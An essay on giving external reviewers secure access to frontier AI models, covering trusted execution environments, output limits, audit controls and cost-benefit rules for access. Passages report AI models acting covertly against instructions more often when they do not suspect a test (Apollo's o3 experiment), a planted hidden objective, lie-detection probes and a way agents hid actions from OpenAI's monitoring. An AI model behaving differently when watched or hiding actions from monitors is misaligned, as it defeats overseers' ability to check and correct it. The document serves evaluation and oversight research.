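OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, tried the approach with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each party could approve or deny every computation, and that the evaluation took less than two hours once the material was in place. The trial showed that a government institute and a developer could operate the system together, but it put no secrets at risk, because the model (GPT-2) and the set of biology questions were already public. According to Trask and colleagues, the trial used only five rows of the question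 dataset.

The 2026 pilot used real secrets. Google ran its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a TEE on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model, using private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

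The pilot doesn't fully support Google DeepMind's (2026) claim that such evaluations eliminate the old compromise, in which either the evaluator handed over its questions or the developer its weights. Google found it too difficult to rebuild the model from open-source components alone, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders can't exactly reproduce the individual builds of the operating system.

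These gaps matter more because, in the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test, with an interest in its score. Trask and colleagues base a TEE's guarantee on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude against the user. The arrangement protected Google's weights well, since they stayed in Google's cloud, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the full design would require.

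Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the extra computing. A developer that wants outside tests before a release should start the paperwork long before the model is ready.

### The ICML 2026 design for studying internals

The pilot tested a model's answers to secret prompts. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a way to study a model's internals as well. The design has three parts:

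- A TEE holds the model and runs the evaluation.
- An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives the reviewer a standard set of measurements without revealing the raw parameters.
- A governed egress pipeline controls what leaves the TEE, to limit how much of the model a reviewer could extract.

To study concealment, a reviewer might use the interface to record the model's activations while it answers 500 questions. A program inside the TEE would then train a simple detector on the recordings to predict when the model is hiding an ability. The activations would never leave the TEE, and the output pipeline would check that the result has the agreed format, log it and release one figure, such as the detector's accuracy on new questions.

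The interface has to restrict activations because they can reveal weights. In the simplest kind of layer, the model multiplies a list of inputs, x, by a table of weights, W, to get a list of outputs, y:

y = Wx

If a table of weights has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, anyone with 10,000 suitable pairs of inputs and outputs can solve for all 100 million weights. The outputs alone contain 100 million numbers, so a strict limit on outgoing data would prevent this while still letting a reviewer send out a detector's accuracy.

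The paper's formal contribution is a threat model, which specifies the attackers the design should resist, and an analysis of the remaining risks. The design aims to limit extraction, not prevent it entirely. The simplest limit is on output size. If at most B bytes can leave each day, then at most B × T bytes can leave in T days, whatever program the reviewer runs. This holds only if data can leave only through the pipeline.

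The paper also describes three setups for the system that distribute trust differently, so that more developers will be willing to take part. It describes the protected hardware as ready for use, but the measurement interface still has to be built and tested. The design is therefore a plausible plan, but not evidence that a developer can safely give reviewers access to its model's internals.

A test of a similar architecture gives some idea of the slowdown. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used a tool from UK AISI to record activations from GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, inside protected hardware. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that encryption made the work about a third slower, compared with 5–7% slower for ordinary use of a model. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform, so it has an interest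 in a good result.

The extra delay occurs because the recording tool makes the main processor send the graphics chips many small instructions instead of one large batch, and the system must encrypt each exchange. But the tool itself slows the model more than the encryption does. In one set of timings, adding the tool without encryption increased the time from 0.45 to 1.57 seconds, and adding encryption increased it to 2.17 seconds. A better recording tool could therefore save more time than faster encryption.

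### Where protected hardware can fail

Researchers have already broken some TEEs in commercial use. *Crossroads* (2026), a paper about digital assets, cites attacks that leak protected data and others that forge attestations. A forged attestation could lead a developer to send its weights to an unprotected machine, or a reviewer to believe that a test ran when it didn't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current TEEs would withstand attack, and suggests that secure evaluations could require new chips.

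Setup mistakes may be a more common problem than broken chips. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns that this technology is very difficult to use securely and lacks mature software for linking attestation to the release of secrets. A TEE also protects weights only while they are inside it. Anthropic notes in a paper on running models on such hardware that an insecure backup elsewhere may defeat the protection.

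For these reasons, a TEE is safest as an extra layer of protection on the developer's well-guarded servers. If the TEE fails there, a thief still has to get past the developer's other defences. On a reviewer's premises, the same failure could expose the whole model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. Until that gap closes, most reviewers will have to rely on simpler arrangements, such as company laptops and code that the developer runs for them.

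### What a limit on outgoing data can stop

A limit on outgoing data protects model weights well because they are so large. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to take one terabyte of weights. The same limit does little to protect a valuable training method, because a page explaining it would get out in less than a second.

| Material | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day | Time at 1 megabyte a day |
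|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 1,000 days | 2,700 years |
| Test transcripts | 100 megabytes | 2.4 hours | 100 days |
| Training code | 2 megabytes | 3 minutes | 2 days |
| A page of insights | 3 kilobytes | 0.3 seconds | 4 minutes |

The limit has to apply to all reviewers together. If ten accounts could each send out a gigabyte a day, someone who controlled all ten could take the weights in 100 days. Compressing the weights to half their size, with some loss of quality, would cut that to 50 days. With a total limit of one gigabyte a day, no more than 14 gigabytes could be sent out during a two-week review, or 1.4% of the original file.

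But 14 gigabytes could hold more than two billion words of the model's answers, which might be enough to train an imitation of it. A limit that protects the weights may therefore be far too loose to prevent this kind of copying, called distillation. A reviewer who needs only scores and short notes could manage with a megabyte a day, which is still over 300 pages of text.

A page of insights is small enough to pass any practical limit on output size, so somebody has to check what the output contains. A member of the developer's staff could do this, but might also block an embarrassing finding. The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes instead that an open-source language model inside a TEE act as the auditor and carry out only commands that both sides have agreed on. It could read a secret training recipe and tell the reviewer whether it includes a promised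 safety step, without revealing the recipe itself. However, the AI auditor might misread the recipe, or the developer might word the document to mislead it, so this approach suits simple factual questions better than difficult judgements.

### RUSI's list of controls

Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for most of the risks in their matrix. Technical controls restrict what a person or program can do, procedural controls govern how people work, and contractual controls set out what each side owes the other. The table gives examples.

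| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | TEEs; environments that block exports | Session logs; rules for storing transcripts | Duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Access to only the functions a test needs | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Ban on collecting data for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning | Time limits on attack tests | Responsible disclosure |
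| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Checks on evaluators | Deadline for reporting dangerous abilities; protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaks | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Checklist for ending access | Fixed end date |

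Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all technical controls. The developer and the reviewer share all contractual controls and most procedural ones, but the developer alone handles procedural controls against capability reconstruction. This division is sensible for a model on the developer's servers, but it fits less well when the weak point is on the reviewer's side, as with the personal server from which a thief took METR's key. The developer couldn't have secured a machine it didn't know about, so the reviewer needs technical duties of its own.

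Sharing responsibility can also lead each side to expect the other to act. For monitoring, an agreement could require the reviewer to announce large tests in advance and the developer to call a named person if usage exceeds the announced amount. Such a call might have exposed the theft of METR's key within days instead of three weeks.

The list has no separate entry for model manipulation, even though Hurel and colleagues consider write access the most dangerous kind. Isolated fine-tuning would address much of this risk if the developer also made sure that an altered test copy could never replace the model customers use.

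Supervised reading rooms and personnel vetting are older measures that reduce some of the remaining risk. A reading room can stop a visitor from photographing a training recipe, but not from remembering it. Vetting may reveal debts, foreign ties or past dishonesty, but it can't predict who will later become careless or accept a bribe.

Technical controls should take priority for protecting model weights, because an expired access key stops working even if its holder is dishonest. To protect know-how, developers have to rely more on contracts and on limiting who sees it.

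### When nobody knows the right question

The main objection to least privilege is that it works only when somebody already knows what to ask. A reviewer who checks whether a developer ran its hacking test may never learn that the staff were more worried about something else. Narrow access can also let the developer choose the evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that access to frontier systems still depends on developers' discretion, so a developer could hide a problem by narrowing the review and calling that good security.

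Random sampling makes it harder for a developer to show only its best records. The developer first fixes a complete list of test runs, and the reviewer then picks some at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one record that reveals a problem follows roughly the same formula as the chance that a team includes at least one compromised reviewer.

If one record in 100 reveals a problem, reading 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding one. If only one record in a list of 10,000 does, reading 300 gives a 3% chance. Sampling is therefore likely to catch widespread failures but will probably miss a single damning document. It also misses anything the developer leaves off the list. To check for omissions, the reviewer can compare the list with an independent source, such as the log of computing jobs. If the log shows 400 test runs and the list only 380, the developer has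 to explain the other 20.

A right to escalate helps only after the reviewer has noticed something wrong. The agreement might give the developer five working days to answer a request for more access, and let the reviewer appeal a refusal to the company's board or a regulator. OpenAI gave investigators of the Hugging Face attack a fuller set of transcripts after they noticed gaps and pointed them out, so asking for more can work. But if the developer makes the final decision on every request, the reviewer can only ask for more access, not challenge a refusal.

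Developers have more reason to grant a request if the reviewer can publicly note a refusal. A reviewer might write that it asked for the test logs of the released version, that the developer refused on security grounds and that it therefore couldn't confirm the published score. Readers learn much more from such a note than from a report that omits the score. The note may have to be vague if describing the request would reveal a secret, such as the existence of an unannounced training technique. A developer could avoid further notes by not inviting the reviewer back, unless a law or contract requires the review.

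These replies largely answer the concern that developers will choose which evidence reviewers see, if reviewers can check that the records are complete. They help less with questions that nobody thought to ask. A random sample of hacking tests won't reveal a problem in another part of the company, and reviewers can escalate only the concerns they already have.

The best way to find such questions is to give a few people broad access before giving a larger team narrow access. Two reviewers could spend the first week reading widely on the developer's machines and interviewing staff, without copying anything or accessing the weights. They would then write specific questions for the rest of the team. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators inside a company could see how it makes decisions in practice and find departures from written policy that are hard to detect remotely.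 The two reviewers would learn more of the developer's secrets than their colleagues would, so any waiting period before joining a rival should apply to them first.

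## Weighing the added risk against what a review can establish

Two reviewers who read widely inside a company for a week will learn secrets that a narrower review would have kept from them. Whether the company should accept that risk depends on how much more the reviewers are likely to establish with the wider access.

The verification gain of a type of access is how much it improves reviewers' chance of finding that a safety claim is false, or of properly confirming it. Suppose reviewers who can only query a model would find a hidden hacking ability 50% of the time, and reviewers who can also study its internals would find it 70% of the time. Access to the internals then has a verification gain of 20 percentage points. The gain depends on what reviewers are checking. The same access would not help them check whether the company reported its incidents on time.

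### Evidence that deeper access finds more

Casper and colleagues made an early case for deeper access in 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite it for the finding that queries alone don't reliably detect jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). A reviewer can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the reviewer thinks of. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous ability, and more time and background information to reduce false positives, in which a test exaggerates one. Their paper reviews other research and doesn't measure either effect.

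In May 2026, Apollo Research reported results from a project with OpenAI in which its researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, the rate at which it acted covertly against its instructions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A reviewer who could only send queries would have recorded a rate of about 13% and could not have discovered that removing the speculation about tests nearly doubled it.

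Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. Apollo Research also cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview. In 6.5% of cases, the analysis found internal signs that the model suspected a test, although the model hadn't written this down. It wrote down such a suspicion in only 0.8%. The 6.5% can't be checked against a known correct answer, so the analysis may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others. Apollo Research carries out evaluations for developers and benefits from wider access, but the o3 experiment is still good evidence that a model's behaviour in a test can mislead reviewers.

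For some problems, the timing of access matters more than its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model, however deep, couldn't have caught or prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

Access to a company's records and staff also lets reviewers verify more. Brundage and colleagues expect that an audit of a few weeks, at an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but the auditors would accept most of the company's statements without checking them. An audit of several months, at $1 million or more, would draw on direct evidence and should also catch cherry-picked results and staff who ignore written policy. They expect it would still miss a secret training run or a long, careful deception.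 Few audits have been deep enough to test these expert expectations.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

More data or computing power can sometimes make up for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far this works. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to carry out the audit, and varied three resources:

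- Access, written ℓ, starts with the model's answer alone. The next step adds the scores behind the answer, and further steps add the model's hidden layers, beginning with the one nearest the output.
- Data, n, is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor can use.
- Computing power, p, is the number of adjustable values in the probe.

For each combination, they trained probes many times and kept the best result:

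P(ℓ, n, p) = the best score that any of the probes achieved with those resources

Combinations of access depth and number of queries that have the same score form a level curve. If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries. A better-designed probe might do better with the same resources, so P is a minimum.

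The three audits gave very different results. The scores for detecting swapped answers and lies measure the probability that the probe ranks a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Audit | Models | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Each cuts the error by up to 0.10 |
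| Detect a developer that reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | More queries help up to about 100 per model; bigger probes rarely help |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Without hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 |

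The fairness audit needed little access because the answers contained the information, and the auditor mainly needed more of them. But no number of answers was enough to detect swapped ones. This matters when reviewing a dishonest developer, who can easily replace an answer but would find it much harder to fake all the internal activity that should have produced it.

For detecting lies, more transcripts made up for only part of the missing access. A probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. A probe given both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. A developer could therefore show a reviewer only the hidden layer nearest the output without weakening the audit much, at least for most of the models tested. Mistral's model was an exception because adding deeper layers kept improving the score.

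These figures probably overstate what reviewers would gain, because reviewers of frontier models are usually looking for deception that nobody has labelled in advance. When Goyal and colleagues tested the lie detectors on kinds of lie that the probes hadn't been trained on, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, deeper access made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies.

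Goyal and colleagues also mention an earlier auditing game in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to an API did not. One game isn't enough to estimate how often the extra access makes a difference, but it is closer to a real safety review than the experiments with small classifiers are.

### The decision rule

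For each extra piece of access, a developer can compare the expected benefit:

(chance of a serious problem) × (rise in detection) × (chance the finding changes a decision) × (harm averted)

with the expected cost:

(added chance of theft) × (harm of theft)

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a serious problem, and supervised access to its internals would raise the chance of detecting that problem from 50% to 70%. Suppose also that a finding would have a 50% chance of changing a decision, such as when to release the model. The access then adds a 0.5% chance of averting the harm (5% × 20% × 50%). If it also adds a 0.05% chance of theft, it is worthwhile unless theft would do more than ten times as much harm as the review could avert.

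The table applies the same calculation to other cases. All the figures are illustrative, and the last row assumes, as before, a 2.4% yearly risk from a copy of the weights on a reviewer's home server.

| Extra access | Rise in detection | Finding changes a decision | Benefit, as share of harm averted | Added theft risk | Worthwhile unless theft is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised study of internals | 20 points | 50% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10 times as bad |
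| The same, but findings are usually ignored | 20 points | 5% | 0.05% | 0.05% | Equally bad |
| Still deeper access, which adds little | 1 point | 50% | 0.025% | 0.05% | Half as bad |
| A copy on a home server | 20 points | 50% | 0.5% | 2.4% | A fifth as bad |

The third row shows why a developer should judge each piece of access separately. The access in that row adds as much risk as the access in the first row, but very little benefit. If the developer combined the two into one request, the total would still look worthwhile because of the first row's benefit, even if theft were five times as bad as the harm averted.

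The rule is incomplete. If the reviewers would also learn a training method or hold a list of unfixed weaknesses, the harm side needs a separate product for each possible leak. It should also include false alarms, since they may delay a safe model. On the benefit side, the rule omits the value of confirming a true claim, although customers and governments can rely on a model more confidently after a thorough review finds nothing wrong.

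### Findings that change no decision

In the example, ignoring the findings reduces the benefit of the review by a factor of ten but leaves the theft risk unchanged. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside companies "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

A finding can change a decision only if it reaches someone who can act on it. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI's engineers could use the full report to fix the monitoring system, but a customer or legislator who wanted to judge its reliability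 had much less information.

OpenAI has since agreed to better terms with at least one reviewer. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other AI research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's account of its terms. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

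A developer can make findings more useful without giving reviewers any more access. It could announce before the review which results would delay a release, and schedule the review so that the results arrive in time. If the findings had a 5% chance of changing a decision and these steps raised it to 50%, the expected benefit would rise tenfold with no added risk of theft. When a developer hasn't made such a commitment, reviewers should probably ask for one before they ask to see more of the model.

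### Reviews that make theft harder

A review can also reduce the risk of theft, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who adds 0.1 percentage points of risk but finds a flaw whose repair removes 0.5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI says its work with the two government bodies led to "real-world security improvements". In the test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide many of their actions. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

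None of these flaws was reported as a way to steal weights, so they don't support a particular figure such as 0.5 points. A developer could instead work out how likely a review must be to produce such a finding for it to break even on security. In the example, that chance is 20%, which a review of server security might well have.

The developer should count only the security improvements it wouldn't have made without the review. If it already hires testers to attack its systems every quarter, a safety reviewer may find little that those testers would have missed. The developer also has to fix what the reviewer finds. A report describing a weakness adds to the risk until the weakness is fixed, because a thief could steal the report.

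### Who bears the costs

The developer, the reviewer and the public would each weigh the same access differently. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses much of its commercial lead, while the public suffers any attacks that the thief carries out with the model. If a review misses a dangerous ability, most of the harm also falls on the public. An unfavourable finding embarrasses only the developer, which also bears most of the cost of a delayed release.

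Suppose that the review could avert $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $1 billion, and that a theft would cost $30 billion, of which the developer would bear $20 billion. With the 0.5% and 0.05% from the first example, the sums are:

| | Expected benefit of access | Expected cost of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $50 million | $15 million |
| The developer alone | $5 million | $10 million |

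The review would benefit society but leave the developer worse off. A developer could therefore refuse access based on an accurate estimate of its own risk and still make the wrong decision for everyone else. Paying for the review wouldn't fix this unless the payment also covered the developer's expected loss. Liability for harm that a review would have prevented could bring the developer's incentives closer to society's.

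A developer can also be too willing to grant access. If a stolen model would mainly help terrorists and barely affect the developer's sales, most of the harm would fall on the public. The developer might then give a well-known reviewer generous access for the publicity, with weaker security than the public would want.

Reviewers also have a bias, toward deeper access. They gain knowledge, reputation and sometimes income from it, and a theft of weights would harm them far less than it would harm the developer. Reviewers should therefore give a specific reason when they request more access, just as developers should when they refuse it.

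### Telling a security objection from a pretext

OpenAI's November agreements show how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a refusal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection." A theft of weights could endanger the public, but the loss of a trade secret may harm only the company, and infeasibility often means that nobody has yet done the engineering. A developer that refuses a request should at least have to say which reason applies.

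A sound security objection identifies the material at risk, who might take it, and how the requested access would help them. For example, both sides can examine the objection "An attacker who took over your laptop could copy these files," and they could address it by having the reviewer use the developer's laptop.

The next check is whether the developer accepts the same risk from other outsiders. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and the testers they hire to break into their systems. If a developer lets thousands of employees at 40 early customers use an unreleased model, it can't convincingly cite the risk of a leak to refuse six reviewers the same use. Similarly, if a data-labelling contractor can read a set of training documents on its own computers, a reviewer with equal security should be able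 to read them on the developer's computers.

A reviewer's access has to be compared with similar kinds of access given to others. An early customer usually gets a model with its safeguards on, while a reviewer may want them off. A cloud provider needs access to the machines for the model to run. A company may also regret accepting a vendor's weak security years ago, in which case it should tighten the vendor's terms as well.

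Outsiders can rarely compare these contracts, because developers keep most of them private. A regulator could compare them in confidence, or a developer could publish the minimum security it requires of each kind of outsider. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. If Anthropic showed Accenture material that it refused to show an equally secure nonprofit, security concerns couldn't explain the refusal. There is no public sign that Anthropic has done this, and it has given METR's team employee-like access.

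Apollo Research proposes that if a developer's own staff used a particular kind of access to test a model, outside evaluators should get something equivalent, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable because only the developer knows how its staff ran the tests. But the same access is riskier if the outsiders work on less secure machines, so the rule should also require equal security.

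Limits on whom reviewers may talk to are harder to justify on security grounds. OpenAI pre-approves the employees that Apollo Research's team can interview, and if someone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

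OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Its security argument for restricting access is fairly strong for Slack as a whole, which probably contains secrets from every part of the company, but weaker for the channels where staff discuss safety incidents. The argument is weakest for interviews with safety staff, who can decline to answer questions about model design. The fairest evidence will be how often OpenAI turns down requests for further interviews and whether it gives reasons.

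The access a developer has already allowed is also informative. During the test of its monitoring, OpenAI let two outside researchers study internal code and documents. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises. If OpenAI later refused comparable access to code under the same conditions, it would have to explain what had changed.

### What a refusal can reveal

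Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they want a fair way to settle disputes. How much an auditor should infer from a refusal depends on how often an honest developer would also refuse.

Suppose that 5% of developers have something serious to hide. If 60% of those developers would refuse a request for access, and 20% of the others would refuse for ordinary security reasons, then of 1,000 developers, 30 with something to hide and 190 without would refuse. About 14% of the developers that refuse (30 ÷ 220) would therefore have a serious problem. A refusal should raise suspicion slightly, but most developers that refuse would have nothing serious to hide.

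Now suppose the reviewer offers to work under escort on the developer's own machines and take no copies. That addresses most security objections, so perhaps only 2% of the innocent developers would still refuse, or 19 of the 1,000 developers. If developers with a serious problem refuse at the same rate as before, 30 of them will refuse, and the chance that a developer that refuses has a serious problem is 30 ÷ 49, or about 61%. The figures are invented, but they show why reviewers should offer the safest workable arrangement before they infer anything from a refusal.

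### The developers' best case for refusal

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, set out its members' general position in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). The Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need, protecting training data and weights, and requiring assessors to prove they can handle privileged access before they receive it. It also notes that few organisations can yet carry out rigorous, secure assessments, and that repeating a developer's tests may require technology the developer can't share securely.

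A developer could make a strong case for refusing deep access. It might argue that a stolen model could help a hostile state for years, and that the outside team has never had to withstand an attack by such a state. It could add that its own specialists know the model far better and have already tested it for months. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the first look inside a model may bring most of the benefit, in which case full access would add much more risk than knowledge. Developers also have a commercial reason to refuse, since Reuters reports that they fear reviewers will take secrets to rivals.

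This is a good case against giving a reviewer a copy of the weights, but a much weaker one against supervised work on the developer's premises, where the reviewers' own defences matter less, or against reading records that don't reveal how to build the model. Reviewers can also repeat a test where the technology it requires is already kept. Requiring them to prove their security is fair as long as the developer states in advance what would count as proof, because otherwise it can keep asking for more.

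The developer's months of internal testing may well lower the chance of a serious problem from 5% to, say, 2%, but outsiders can't know that without examining the tests. A review is also most valuable when the internal team is wrong. In its November 2025 statement, OpenAI gives protection against blind spots as one of its reasons for using outside assessors. A developer that accepts this reason can't justify refusing a review solely because it is confident in its own work.

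The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches a threshold for dangerous abilities. The decision rule gives this view some support. A problem is more likely in such a model and would do more harm, but theft of the model would also do more harm. If both harms grow tenfold, their ratio stays the same, so only the greater chance of a problem strengthens the case for access. Reviews of the most dangerous models therefore need better security as well as greater depth.

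### Losses that nobody can undo

Refusing access is cautious only if the developer also delays the release. A developer that refuses today can still grant access next month, but it can't recover weights that someone has copied. Releasing a model can also do permanent harm, because someone who uses it to learn how to make a pathogen will still know how after the developer withdraws it. A developer that needs six months to set up a secure room for reviewers should either hold the model back for six months or find another way to answer the reviewers' question before release.

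Irreversible harm also makes the most likely outcome a poor guide to the expected harm. Suppose a theft has a 90% chance of costing $1 billion and a 10% chance of costing $1 trillion. The average is about $101 billion, so a developer that considered only the most likely outcome would underestimate the expected harm about a hundredfold. The harm a review averts should be averaged in the same way, since most of the problems that would otherwise be missed may be minor and a few catastrophic.

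Some developers may not want to accept a small chance of disaster even when the expected benefit of a review outweighs the expected harm. They could set a ceiling on the yearly theft risk that all outsiders together may add. With a ceiling of 0.1 percentage points, a developer could allow two reviews that each add 0.05 points, and would choose the two with the greatest verification gain. The ceiling should include customers and vendors. Otherwise, a developer could accept two percentage points of added risk to increase sales but reject a reviewer who would add only 0.05.

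It also helps to start with access that the developer can end immediately, such as the ability to query a model. Reviewers should see the most valuable training methods last, if they need them at all, because the developer can't withdraw what a reviewer remembers.

### Probabilities that nobody can estimate well

Nobody knows the true values for the decision rule, and plausible guesses lead to opposite answers. Suppose the chance of a serious problem is between 1% and 10%, the rise in detection between 5 and 30 points, and the chance of changing a decision between 5% and 50%. The benefit is then between 0.0025% and 1.5% of the harm averted, a 600-fold range. If the added theft risk is between 0.01% and 0.1%, the point at which theft is bad enough to make access not worthwhile could be anywhere from a fortieth of the harm averted to 150 times that harm. Either side could therefore choose plausible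 figures that support the answer it wanted.

The rule is more reliable for choosing between two ways of answering the same question, because many of the unknown values cancel out. If reviewers would detect a problem equally well on the developer's premises or with a copy at home, the arrangement with the lower theft risk is better, whatever the chance of a problem or the harm of a theft. Reading incident records on a system with no route to the weights adds almost no risk of weight theft, so even a small gain in verification can justify it.

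In harder cases, the developer and the reviewer can each write down their estimates and see where they differ. They might agree on everything except whether the added theft risk is 0.01% or 1%. Hiring testers to attack the proposed arrangement would then be more useful than arguing further about the importance of openness. If they disagree about whether findings would change a decision, the developer could settle much of the disagreement by publicly committing to act on them.

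Researchers could also measure the rise in detection by planting known flaws in models, as in the auditing game, and giving the same models to teams with different access. They would need many flaws. If one team found 10 out of 20 and a team with deeper access found 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the teams found 100 and 140 out of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would be about 11 to 29 percentage points. Still, the result would apply best to flaws like the planted ones. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, for example, did much worse on new kinds of lie.
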